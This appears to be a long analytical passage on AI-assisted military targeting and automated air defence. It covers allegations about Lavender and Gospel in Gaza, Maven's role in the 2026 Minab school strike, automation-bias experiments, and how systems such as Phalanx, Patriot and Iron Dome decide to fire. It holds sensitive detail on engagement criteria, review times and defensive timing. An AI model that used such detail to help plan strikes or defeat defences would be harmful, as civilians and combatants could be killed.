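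Suppose the software proposes attacking a walled compound that it has labelled a naval headquarters. The reviewer has to find out what evidence supports the label and how old it is. Three reports may all come from one informant. The compound may also have become a clinic since it was a headquarters, so the reviewer needs a recent image and a list of protected sites, and should look for evidence against the label as well as for it. The reviewer must then consider the people nearby, the expected military advantage, and whether a smaller warhead or a strike at night would reduce the harm. If hours pass before the attack, someone must check again.

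Twenty minutes is not much time for all this. In two minutes, a reviewer can probably check only the paperwork, by confirming that the coordinates match the named building and that someone has filled in the harm estimate.

### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed allegations of hasty approval concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an article by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. All six served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets, according to a summary by Common Dreams. Outsiders have not been able to examine the software or its records.

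According to the officers, Lavender learned from data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. Belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the rating. People with innocent reasons for such behaviour can also score highly. The sources mentioned police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had acquired a phone that once belonged to an operative. +972 Magazine reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

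Staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and reportedly found that about 10 percent did not have the suspected affiliation. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. At that error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 wrongly identified, but this is an illustration, not a count of mistaken attacks. The sources said that the cut-off moved over time, so the sample may not represent the longest list, and the army did not attack everyone on it. Staff also checked only affiliation, not whether a given strike would be lawful or whether the person would be at the address when the bomb fell.

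In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. A source in the passage describes human personnel as often only a "rubber stamp". The armed groups have few or no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake, but the check could not catch a wrongly marked man.

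Less is known about how humans review Gospel's targets. An earlier +972 investigation, summarised by The Conversation, reported that the system generates targets "almost automatically" and quoted a former intelligence officer who called the result "a mass assassination factory". The Israeli military said in November 2023 that Gospel helps to produce targets quickly by giving recommendations to a human analyst, who compares them with their own identification. The figures of 10 percent and 20 seconds describe Lavender, not Gospel.

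The military replied that Lavender's output is advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a longer statement to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

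The two accounts contradict each other about what the software does. They conflict less about the review than they first appear to, because the military described its directives and the officers described what they did under pressure. The army could have required independent examination even if officers spent only 20 seconds on it. Testimony from six people with direct experience is good evidence that cursory approval happened, but not of how common it was across the army. Logs of review times and rejections could show that, but the military has not published any.

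### The 2026 campaign against Iran

American officials have confirmed on the record that they used AI in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that a "variety of advanced AI tools" was helping leaders make decisions faster than the enemy could react. Cooper also said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

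It is much less clear how many strikes began as machine nominations. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. However, the New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. US forces also struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so the earlier reports may have confused the number of strikes with the number of suggestions. "Suggested" could also mean that Claude summarised or sorted targets that people or other programs had put on the list.

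The school in Minab was on the American target list, as The Washington Post (2026) established in March, and was not hit by a stray missile. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site was entered into Maven under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

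There are two accounts of why the checks failed. As the previous section described, some staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, but it did not. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites CNN sources who say senior commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence was severely out of date, for reasons of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. Both accounts can be true if they concern different programs or different people. Better software would help staff who relied on an alert that didn't exist, but it would do little to stop commanders from bypassing alerts.

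Other safeguards had been weakened or left optional. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. US doctrine provides for target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but commanders may skip it. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command did so.

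| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI to combine intelligence and match targets with weapons | Named Pentagon officials | Established |
| A US missile hit the school because old data labelled it military | Preliminary inquiry described by unnamed officials; satellite images of the altered site | Well supported, though Washington has not formally accepted responsibility |
| Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry | Reported, with the inquiry unpublished |
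| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | Reported, with the inquiry unpublished |
| The strike was a war crime | A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" | A formal finding, but not a court judgment |
| AI chose the school on its own | No published evidence | Unsupported |

The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. The Pentagon's own report, which would settle several points in the table, was still unreleased on 26 November. It had been nearly complete for months when officials decided to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike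 past November midterms*.

### Experiments on automation bias

Nobody knows what the officers involved in Gaza and Minab would have decided without the machine's advice, so those cases can't show how far it changed their judgement. Researchers can measure the effect of such advice in experiments by giving people right and wrong advice and recording what they decide.

The largest experiment on automation bias with a military theme is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants made an initial identification of an aircraft, and some then received a suggestion attributed to a human analyst or an AI before they could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among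 the most knowledgeable. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make reviewers more credulous than no course. However, the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes had no consequences.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, raised the imagined stakes. In two experiments with a total of 558 people, participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which kind an unmarked image was and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance. Some of this deference may have been sensible, because the task left people unsure of their own memory,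 which gave them reason to listen to a second opinion. But they had no good reason to think the robot's opinion was informed.

Professional skill only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Because these were specialists doing their normal work, the result is more worrying for targeting than one from internet volunteers would be.

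Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a course in using AI. One group received sound advice from a language model on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored an average of 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73 percent.

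None of these experiments tested officers who approve strikes, so none measured how often those officers catch a wrong nomination. Officers may be more careful because lives depend on them. But they also work through the night, under orders to keep up the pace, and unlike the radiologists, they may never learn the right answer. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a qualified person who looks at a wrong nomination will usually notice the error.

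### The arithmetic of review

In eight hours, a reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each of 24 nominations or two minutes on each of 240. If 10 percent of the 240 are wrong, there are 24 errors. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them lets about 5 through, while one who catches 20 percent lets about 19 through.

| Nominations | Minutes each | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
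| 24 | 20 | 2.4 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 240 | 2 | 24 | 80% | 5 |
| 240 | 2 | 24 | 20% | 19 |

The second row is optimistic, because it assumes that a two-minute review is as good as a 20-minute one. If the catch rate drops to 20 percent, mistaken approvals rise about fortyfold, because there are ten times as many nominations and the weaker review misses four times as many of the errors among them. The software's error rate is the same in every row, so a force could test the software thoroughly, find no deterioration and still hit many more wrong targets.

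Both catch rates are assumptions. The lower one seems plausible because it is about what the inexperienced radiologists achieved when the suggestion was wrong, and they did not have a two-minute limit.

At the reported 20 seconds per name, one officer could review Lavender's reported 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. Spending 20 minutes on each name would take the same officer 1,542 days. To do the longer review in 26 days, an army would need about sixty times as many reviewers, all of whom must be able to read intelligence.

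The number of strikes is a poor guide to how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Planners can review a list weeks before a war, so 1,000 strikes in a day may not require 1,000 approvals that day. But in the Iranian case, officials said that the demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing intelligence are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

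More time helps only if the reviewer can check another source. Someone who spent 20 minutes rereading the old database entry for Minab would have approved the school as a target with more confidence than someone who spent two. A recent commercial satellite image would have raised doubts within seconds.

### Remedies, and the case for the software

One proposal is to hide the machine's confidence until the reviewer has made a judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did, though people liked them less. The approach is harder to apply to target review than to the meal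 task, because the reviewer already knows that the software proposed every target in the queue, and hiding its confidence conceals only how strongly it recommended each one.

A force could get around this by mixing in objects that the software had rejected and old cases known to be wrong. Airport security does something similar when it projects fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners spot them. The planted cases would take up reviewers' time, and the force would have to ensure that none of them reached a weapon. But it would learn what share of wrong targets its reviewers catch, which it now seems to take on trust.

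Requiring written reasons for approval takes fewer resources. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people performing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. The questions on the form matter a great deal, because an approver can tick "reviewed and approved" in a second but must look for the date of the newest image and the best evidence against the target. The benefit disappears if a language model drafts the answers from the same file that produced the nomination.

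Separate roles protect against a different weakness, people's reluctance to reject their own work. If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of the errors independently, only about 1 of the 24 errors gets past both. If the second reviewer sees only the first one's file, close to 5 may still get through. The second reviewer therefore needs other sources and should preferably report to someone else. A civilian-harm team can meet both needs if it is staffed and commanders consult it.

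Of these measures, only a cap on nominations directly protects the time reviewers have for each one, but it is also the measure commanders will resist most. In the example, a cap of 24 prevents almost all the mistaken approvals but leaves about 190 genuine targets unreviewed that day, some of which may be launchers about to fire. A limit per reviewer is easier to defend than a limit on the whole force, because a commander who wants more targets can assign more people. Reviewers could also spend more time on the nominations that look riskiest, but this would not have helped in Minab, where the record described a military facility and gave no sign of children.

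People who defend the software point first to the record of targeting without it. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that July that the agency had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms-procurement office as the target, and that the databases used to check it still had the embassy at its former address. The bombing resembles the Minab case, but it involved no AI. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that merely copies current tasks will speed up such errors. He also thinks armies rarely get tools for preventing harm because they rarely ask for them.

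Such tools are plausible, because a program can compare every nominated building with public maps and check the date of every image, as thoroughly for the 240th nomination as for the first. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Maven received dozens of changes after Minab, including the function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and others that help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the re-examination had already caught some anomalies.

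This seems the best argument for using software in target review, and it favours a machine that objects to targets over one that proposes them. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative database, so an old label may return in the next plan. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that general-purpose models often marked the school as a target when the evaluation company Vals showed them recent images of the Minab site. Reviewers may also treat the absence of a warning as clearance, which is roughly what some staff did before the strike. A warning is more useful if it blocks the nomination until a named person explains in writing why it should proceed. Commanders in a hurry could still override it, but the decision would be recorded under their names.

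Armies do not publish comparable error rates, so it is hard to say whether AI-assisted targeting has so far harmed fewer civilians than older methods. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm there rose after Maven arrived in December 2017, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes that year, so the software was not necessarily the cause.

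Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the mistake resembled the one in Kabul two years later, because the vehicle was real and only its purpose was misjudged.

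Lewis considers the check after a strike more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision, because without it nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. After Minab, the Pentagon completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. By early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen reports that Central Command restricted access to the interviews from that investigation to a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

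## Air and missile defences that fire on preset conditions

A ship's crew under missile attack can't postpone firing, as a staff officer who doubts a machine-proposed target usually can, so navies and armies let machines run the whole sequence from search to firing long before anyone talked about military AI. The first automatic air defence system, the American Mark 56, dates from the Second World War. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries, but included only defences with a supervised autonomous mode for attacks too fast for people to answer.

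### Phalanx, from search to kill assessment

The best-known example is Phalanx, a ship gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980. Its radar, computer and six-barrelled 20 mm cannon share one rotating mount. It is the ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past its longer-range weapons. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result by itself.

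Phalanx's search antenna sweeps the sky, and its computer calculates the range, speed, course and altitude of each object it detects. According to SIPRI, the gun engages only if the object is getting closer, its predicted path would hit the ship, and its speed is between a lower and an upper limit. This target profile describes the object's motion, not who owns it, and Phalanx has no equipment for recognising friendly aircraft.

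If an object fits the profile, the mount turns towards it, and a more precise antenna with a narrower view takes over tracking at about 8 km. The gun usually opens fire at about 2 km, when a hit is likely, and shoots 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim until they meet. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds.

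Kill assessment is difficult because wreckage falling towards a ship can move much like an intact missile. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the rounds struck another ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

The crew decides beforehand when to switch the gun on, whether it may fire by itself or only recommend firing, and what speed limits to set. On the current version, operators can also look at a target through an infrared camera before engaging it. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, recommends this for helicopters and fast boats.

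An operator supervises Phalanx in automatic mode and can stop it at any time. But a missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the last 2 km in just over two seconds. Nobody can judge whether a burst is justified and stop it in that time, though an operator can prevent the next one. Supervision is therefore better at keeping an error from recurring than at preventing the first wrong shot. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) makes a similar argument about the Patriot air-defence system, which people could halt once it was clearly malfunctioning.

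### Seconds to impact

A missile that skims a few metres above the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is roughly 20 km from the ship. At 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound, it arrives about 67 seconds later, and at 900 m/s about 22 seconds later. In that time, the radar has to confirm that the object is real, a person or a computer has to identify it, and the ship's own missile has to reach it.

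The last step uses up more time than one might expect. Let *d* be the distance at which the ship detects the missile, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the speed of the interceptor and *T* the delay between detection and launch. If both fly in a straight line at constant speed, they meet at this distance from the ship:

x = u(d − vT) / (u + v)

Suppose the interceptor flies at 900 m/s and the ship needs three seconds after a miss to recognise it and fire again.

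| Speed of incoming missile | Delay before first launch | First interception | Second interception, if the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 5 s | 13.9 km | 9.7 km |
| 300 m/s | 15 s | 11.6 km | 8.0 km |
| 900 m/s | 5 s | 7.8 km | 2.5 km |
| 900 m/s | 15 s | 3.3 km | 0.3 km, in effect too late |

A crew that takes ten seconds longer to decide loses little against the slower missile, but loses its second shot against the faster one. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, two shots stop 91 percent of missiles and one stops 70 percent, so losing the second shot lets more than three times as many through. The five-second delay is already short compared with Britain's Rapier system, which SIPRI describes as highly automated and which takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile.

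Officers have even less time to approve each shot when several missiles arrive together. If one officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the fourth approval comes after 20 seconds, when a missile flying at 900 m/s is only 2 km away. Extra officers would help, but they would need to avoid firing at the same missile while no one fired at another.

In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the interception about 1.6 km from the ship and the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, which would have left about five seconds before impact. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) would not say why the ship had relied on its shortest-range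 defence. The short distance doesn't prove that the gun fired automatically, because a sailor could have approved the system's recommendation to fire moments earlier.

### From standing order to launch rule

Other automatic defences use longer lists of engagement criteria than Phalanx, but most of the criteria are similar. A speed range excludes birds and most light aircraft. The predicted path shows whether the object threatens anything worth defending. Altitude helps distinguish a missile flying just above the sea from an airliner at cruising height. According to Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026), Patriot's computer calculates an object's speed, altitude and trajectory, and whether it is heading for a protected area such as a base or a city, before a person or the system decides to engage.

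Two further criteria are supposed to protect friendly and civilian aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio challenge, which friendly military aircraft answer. SIPRI points out that IFF can positively identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Staff also enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which the system uses to work out zones where it is safe to shoot. These zones can be wrong if the flight paths are out of date, and a pilot who strays from the planned route may fly into one.

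An automatic launch rule requires all such criteria to be met. The object must be approaching, be going to land inside the protected area, be within the limits for speed and altitude, not have identified itself as friendly, and be in a zone where shooting is allowed. The system must also be in automatic mode, with a launcher ready. Staff can reduce the number of objects the system can attack by adding conditions, or increase it by loosening them. An operator who readies a launcher may not realise that the other conditions are already met. In Iraq in 2003, an order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" was meant as preparation but had the effect of an order to fire.

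Commanders usually set how freely their air defences may fire by giving one of three standing orders. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. If an object approaches a port at 250 m/s, is losing height and doesn't answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an automatic system set to "free" fires, while one set to "hold" waits for a person's order unless the commander has allowed an exception for self-defence.

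The middle order is the hardest to turn into a rule. An officer told to fire only at hostile objects can consider that an airliner is overdue, that a neighbouring unit has just reported a damaged jet, or that the object took off from a friendly base. A computer without that information must infer hostility from motion, because IFF cannot confirm that an object is an enemy. It might classify any fast, descending object that does not respond as hostile, including a damaged friendly fighter returning to base.

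*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, proposes using these orders to govern autonomous weapons generally. It would allow "free" or "tight" against missiles too fast for people to respond to, but require "hold" in a crowded city, with a person authorising each engagement. It makes sense to set a machine's latitude according to its surroundings, and officers already know the terms. But the proposal works only if somebody checks how each system's software defines "tight", since it can be a careful rule in one system and a loose one in another.

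Fixed rules are easier to inspect than the image models that analyse drone video. In an April 2026 paper, ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, contrasts machine learning with the if-then code of Aegis and Patriot, in which the same input gives the same output and engineers can trace the reason. Testers can therefore examine how the system behaves just above and just below each limit. But this doesn't help when the radar supplies a false track or when nobody foresaw a particular combination of inputs.

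### Which mode crews use

Air and missile defences usually allow more automation than their owners use. The main systems differ mostly in how much warning they get and in what else might be flying nearby.

| System | What it protects | Is automatic fire normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | A warship and the ships around it | Exceptional, kept for self-defence against cruise missiles |
| Patriot | Bases, cities and troops | Exceptional against aircraft, usual against ballistic missiles where commanders permit it |
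| Iron Dome | Towns and bases within rocket range | Disputed; officers describe approving the shots |
| Land-based counter-rocket guns | A single base | Probably normal, under supervision |
| Trophy and similar systems | One vehicle | Normal |

Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. It can be used for attack as well as defence, and SIPRI reports that crews reserve its fully automatic mode for defending the ship itself against anti-ship cruise missiles. Naval officers interviewed for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describe a similar division of labour during the Houthi attacks that began in October 2023. Between 10 and 20 sailors keep watch in a dark room full of screens, and the air-defence team flags incoming missiles and approves the firing orders. Their account covers normal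 procedure and doesn't rule out automatic fire in particular engagements.

Patriot's firing modes are the best documented, largely through the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. He calls the two modes semi-automatic, which waits for an operator's approval, and automatic, which fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the system was meant for nuclear war. Patriot operates much lower, where airliners and friendly jets also fly.

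The army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to it when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, because the calculations were too complex and the time too short for a person to take part directly. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement without taking it over. Semi-automatic operation gives them more control but may be too slow for a ballistic missile, and he would have liked a mode between the two.

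The mode also doesn't determine who has permission to fire. After two Patriot accidents in 2003, the US Air Force required crews to get its approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied, although he thought crews often had too little time to ask during a ballistic missile attack. Israel's Patriot crews have worked under a similar rule. One officer told the news site Ynet that she saw an unidentified object approaching, radioed the commander of the air force for permission and pressed the launch button. She said such an episode lasts between 10 and 45 seconds.

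Accounts of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, disagree on whether the computer or a soldier decides to fire. The system predicts where each rocket will land and can ignore those heading for empty ground. According to Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018), the shortest-range rockets and mortars leave fewer than 15 seconds to decide, so the computer chooses alone while five soldiers watch, without time to press a "fire" button. But an Iron Dome officer told The Jerusalem Post, in *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, that he approves the interceptors himself, sometimes with only three to five seconds to decide. The Israeli military's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* similarly credits soldiers who decide in under seven seconds, and a battery commander told Ynet that she decides what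 to intercept and where.

Both versions may be accurate, because SIPRI reports that the choice of mode depends on the threat and the circumstances. The officers describe their own work, so human approval is probably common, but it may involve little judgement when rockets arrive quickly. On 7 October 2023, attackers in Gaza fired about 3,000 rockets in four hours, an average of one every five seconds. Several batteries shared the work, but an officer who commanded one of them that morning told The Jerusalem Post that the response becomes "all automatic in your head". A person who confirms the computer's predicted impact points at that rate adds little to an automatic rule. The same officers do more when they have time. The one who spoke of three to five seconds also recalled asking a superior for permission before shooting down a surveillance drone.

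Defending against ballistic missiles doesn't necessarily require automatic fire. Israel uses Arrow against long-range ballistic missiles, and in Ynet's *'There are nights we'll never forget'*, its crews say that a person operates the button and that there is a good deal of human involvement in each decision. A missile launched from Iran is in the air for about ten minutes or more, much longer than a rocket from Gaza.

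Counter-rocket guns on land are Phalanx mounts on trailers, which the United States first sent to Iraq in 2005 to protect its bases. At sea the gun may also engage fast boats, but on land it can engage only projectiles in the air. SIPRI attributes the difference to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders. A car driving towards a base gate, for example, may be carrying a family rather than a bomb. SIPRI assumes that such last-ditch guns normally fire automatically under supervision, but warns that too little information is public for a detailed comparison.

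Trophy, an Israeli system mounted on tanks, leaves no time for human approval. When its radar detects an anti-tank missile or rocket heading for the vehicle, it fires a countermeasure. All 17 systems of this type in SIPRI's dataset were designed to carry out the whole sequence automatically. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker had fired it from at least 400 metres away. A person takes about 300 milliseconds just to press a button after seeing an expected light. ARI wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, but its proposal exempts time-critical defences. Systems like Trophy need that exemption because they have to fire sooner.

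The crew can switch Trophy off. On an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the link to the remote operator fails, so its designers accepted a risk to the vehicle to keep a person able to intervene. Trophy can also calculate where a shot came from. If it passes this location to the crew, a person decides whether to shoot back. Letting Trophy return fire automatically would require little extra sensing, but it would delegate the decision to fire at a person rather than a rocket.

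### What makes missile defence suitable, and where the conditions fail

Automatic interception is easier to justify than most delegation of targeting, for four reasons. The target is distinctive. Few harmless things fly straight at a ship at 900 m/s, so a close-in gun should produce far fewer false alerts than a detector looking for launchers on a motorway. The protected area is small, so the system can ignore anything on course to miss the ship or vehicle it protects. The system is also active only briefly, and a gun that is on for ten minutes encounters fewer unusual situations than one that is on for a year. Finally, the target usually has nobody aboard, and destroying an empty drone by mistake wastes ammunition without killing anyone.

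The legal judgement is simpler, too. Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such systems have mostly attacked military objectives by nature, such as enemy missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A commander can decide in advance that an incoming missile is a lawful target, because nothing about an individual missile is likely to change that. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation concerned about autonomous weapons, acknowledges in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that guns such as Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical objections than other types of autonomous weapon.

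Robotic sentry guns resemble close-in guns but are designed to detect people. They sense body heat and movement but, according to SIPRI, can't tell a civilian from a soldier. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to work without human approval, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can shoot. According to DODAAM, all users at the time of SIPRI's study had chosen that mode. The gun's automation was no more advanced than that of Phalanx, so the buyers were evidently concerned about what it would shoot at.

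A crew can limit the risk of accidental fire by switching an automatic gun on only under threat, but the crew must then recognise the threat in time, a problem that supporters of tight limits sometimes overlook. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx gun was on standby because the crew expected no attack. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

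Slow drones weaken the first condition. A naval officer told Ziezulewicz that he recognises a missile from Yemen by its speed and origin, whereas drones "just act like airplanes". A minimum speed low enough to include drones also includes helicopters and light aircraft. But slow targets also give people more time to decide. A drone flying at 50 m/s needs 400 seconds to cover 20 km, which is enough to check its identity, call a superior or send a jet to look. Automatic fire is therefore often least necessary against the targets that are hardest to identify automatically. There isn't enough time for these checks when radar detects a small, low-flying drone only at the last moment, or when dozens arrive at once.

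An error is much more serious when the target is a crewed aircraft. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against such aircraft because its rules could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Keeping a person in charge does not eliminate such errors. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that Aegis had correctly reported as climbing. Still, fighters generally fly more slowly than the fastest missiles, which leaves more time for a second check.

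The recent war in the Gulf provides little evidence about automatic air defence. *Red Status. Possible incoming* (Harding, 2026) reports that Kuwait's air defences faced hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles and drones. On 1 March 2026, they mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) relays a claim by Iranian pilots that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the jets in the confusion caused by the Iranians' own raid. The pilots spoke on Iranian state television and had reason to boast, so their account is weak evidence. Because it has not been established whether the fire was automatic, the incident is not evidence for or against automatic defence.

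Even when a system protects only a small area, debris from its interceptions can endanger people outside it. At sea most fragments fall into the water, but over a city they can hit people. Iron Dome's interceptors explode close to a rocket, and DW's *How Israel's air defense system works* warns that the falling pieces can still do considerable damage. An interceptor can also go astray. On 9 March 2026 an explosion in a residential part of Bahrain injured at least 32 people. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone, but an academic analysis examined by Reuters (2026) concluded that an interceptor from an American-operated Patriot battery was probably involved. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, lists both explanations.

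If the analysis is right, a few seconds for human approval might not have helped, because an officer in that position concentrates on the incoming object, not the houses under the interceptor's path. Commanders can address that danger earlier, when they decide where to put the battery and in which directions it may fire. Systems like Trophy pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since soldiers and civilians may be standing beside the tank. SIPRI found no reports of civilian casualties from Trophy in Gaza in 2014, but as of 2017 the United States had never formally fielded such a system, partly because of this risk.

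Crowded airspace undermines several conditions at once. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that if an unknown object were flying towards an American carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots, he would first assume it was a returning F-18. If a drone appears at the same bearing and range but lower down, the radar or the crew may swap the two tracks, so that every later calculation applies to the wrong object. Sand and weather over the Red Sea also produce false tracks that seem to approach the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Sailors dismiss so many of these that they may eventually dismiss a real missile, but an automatic system that never dismissed them might fire when there is no target.

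In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in this kind of traffic. Ships try to avoid such mistakes by sharing their radar pictures and agreeing on what each object is. The former commander explained that an operator can force a label such as "hostile" onto an object in the shared system even if another ship disagrees. If automatic launch rules relied on that label, one operator's mistake could make several ships fire.

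## Accidents with automated air defence

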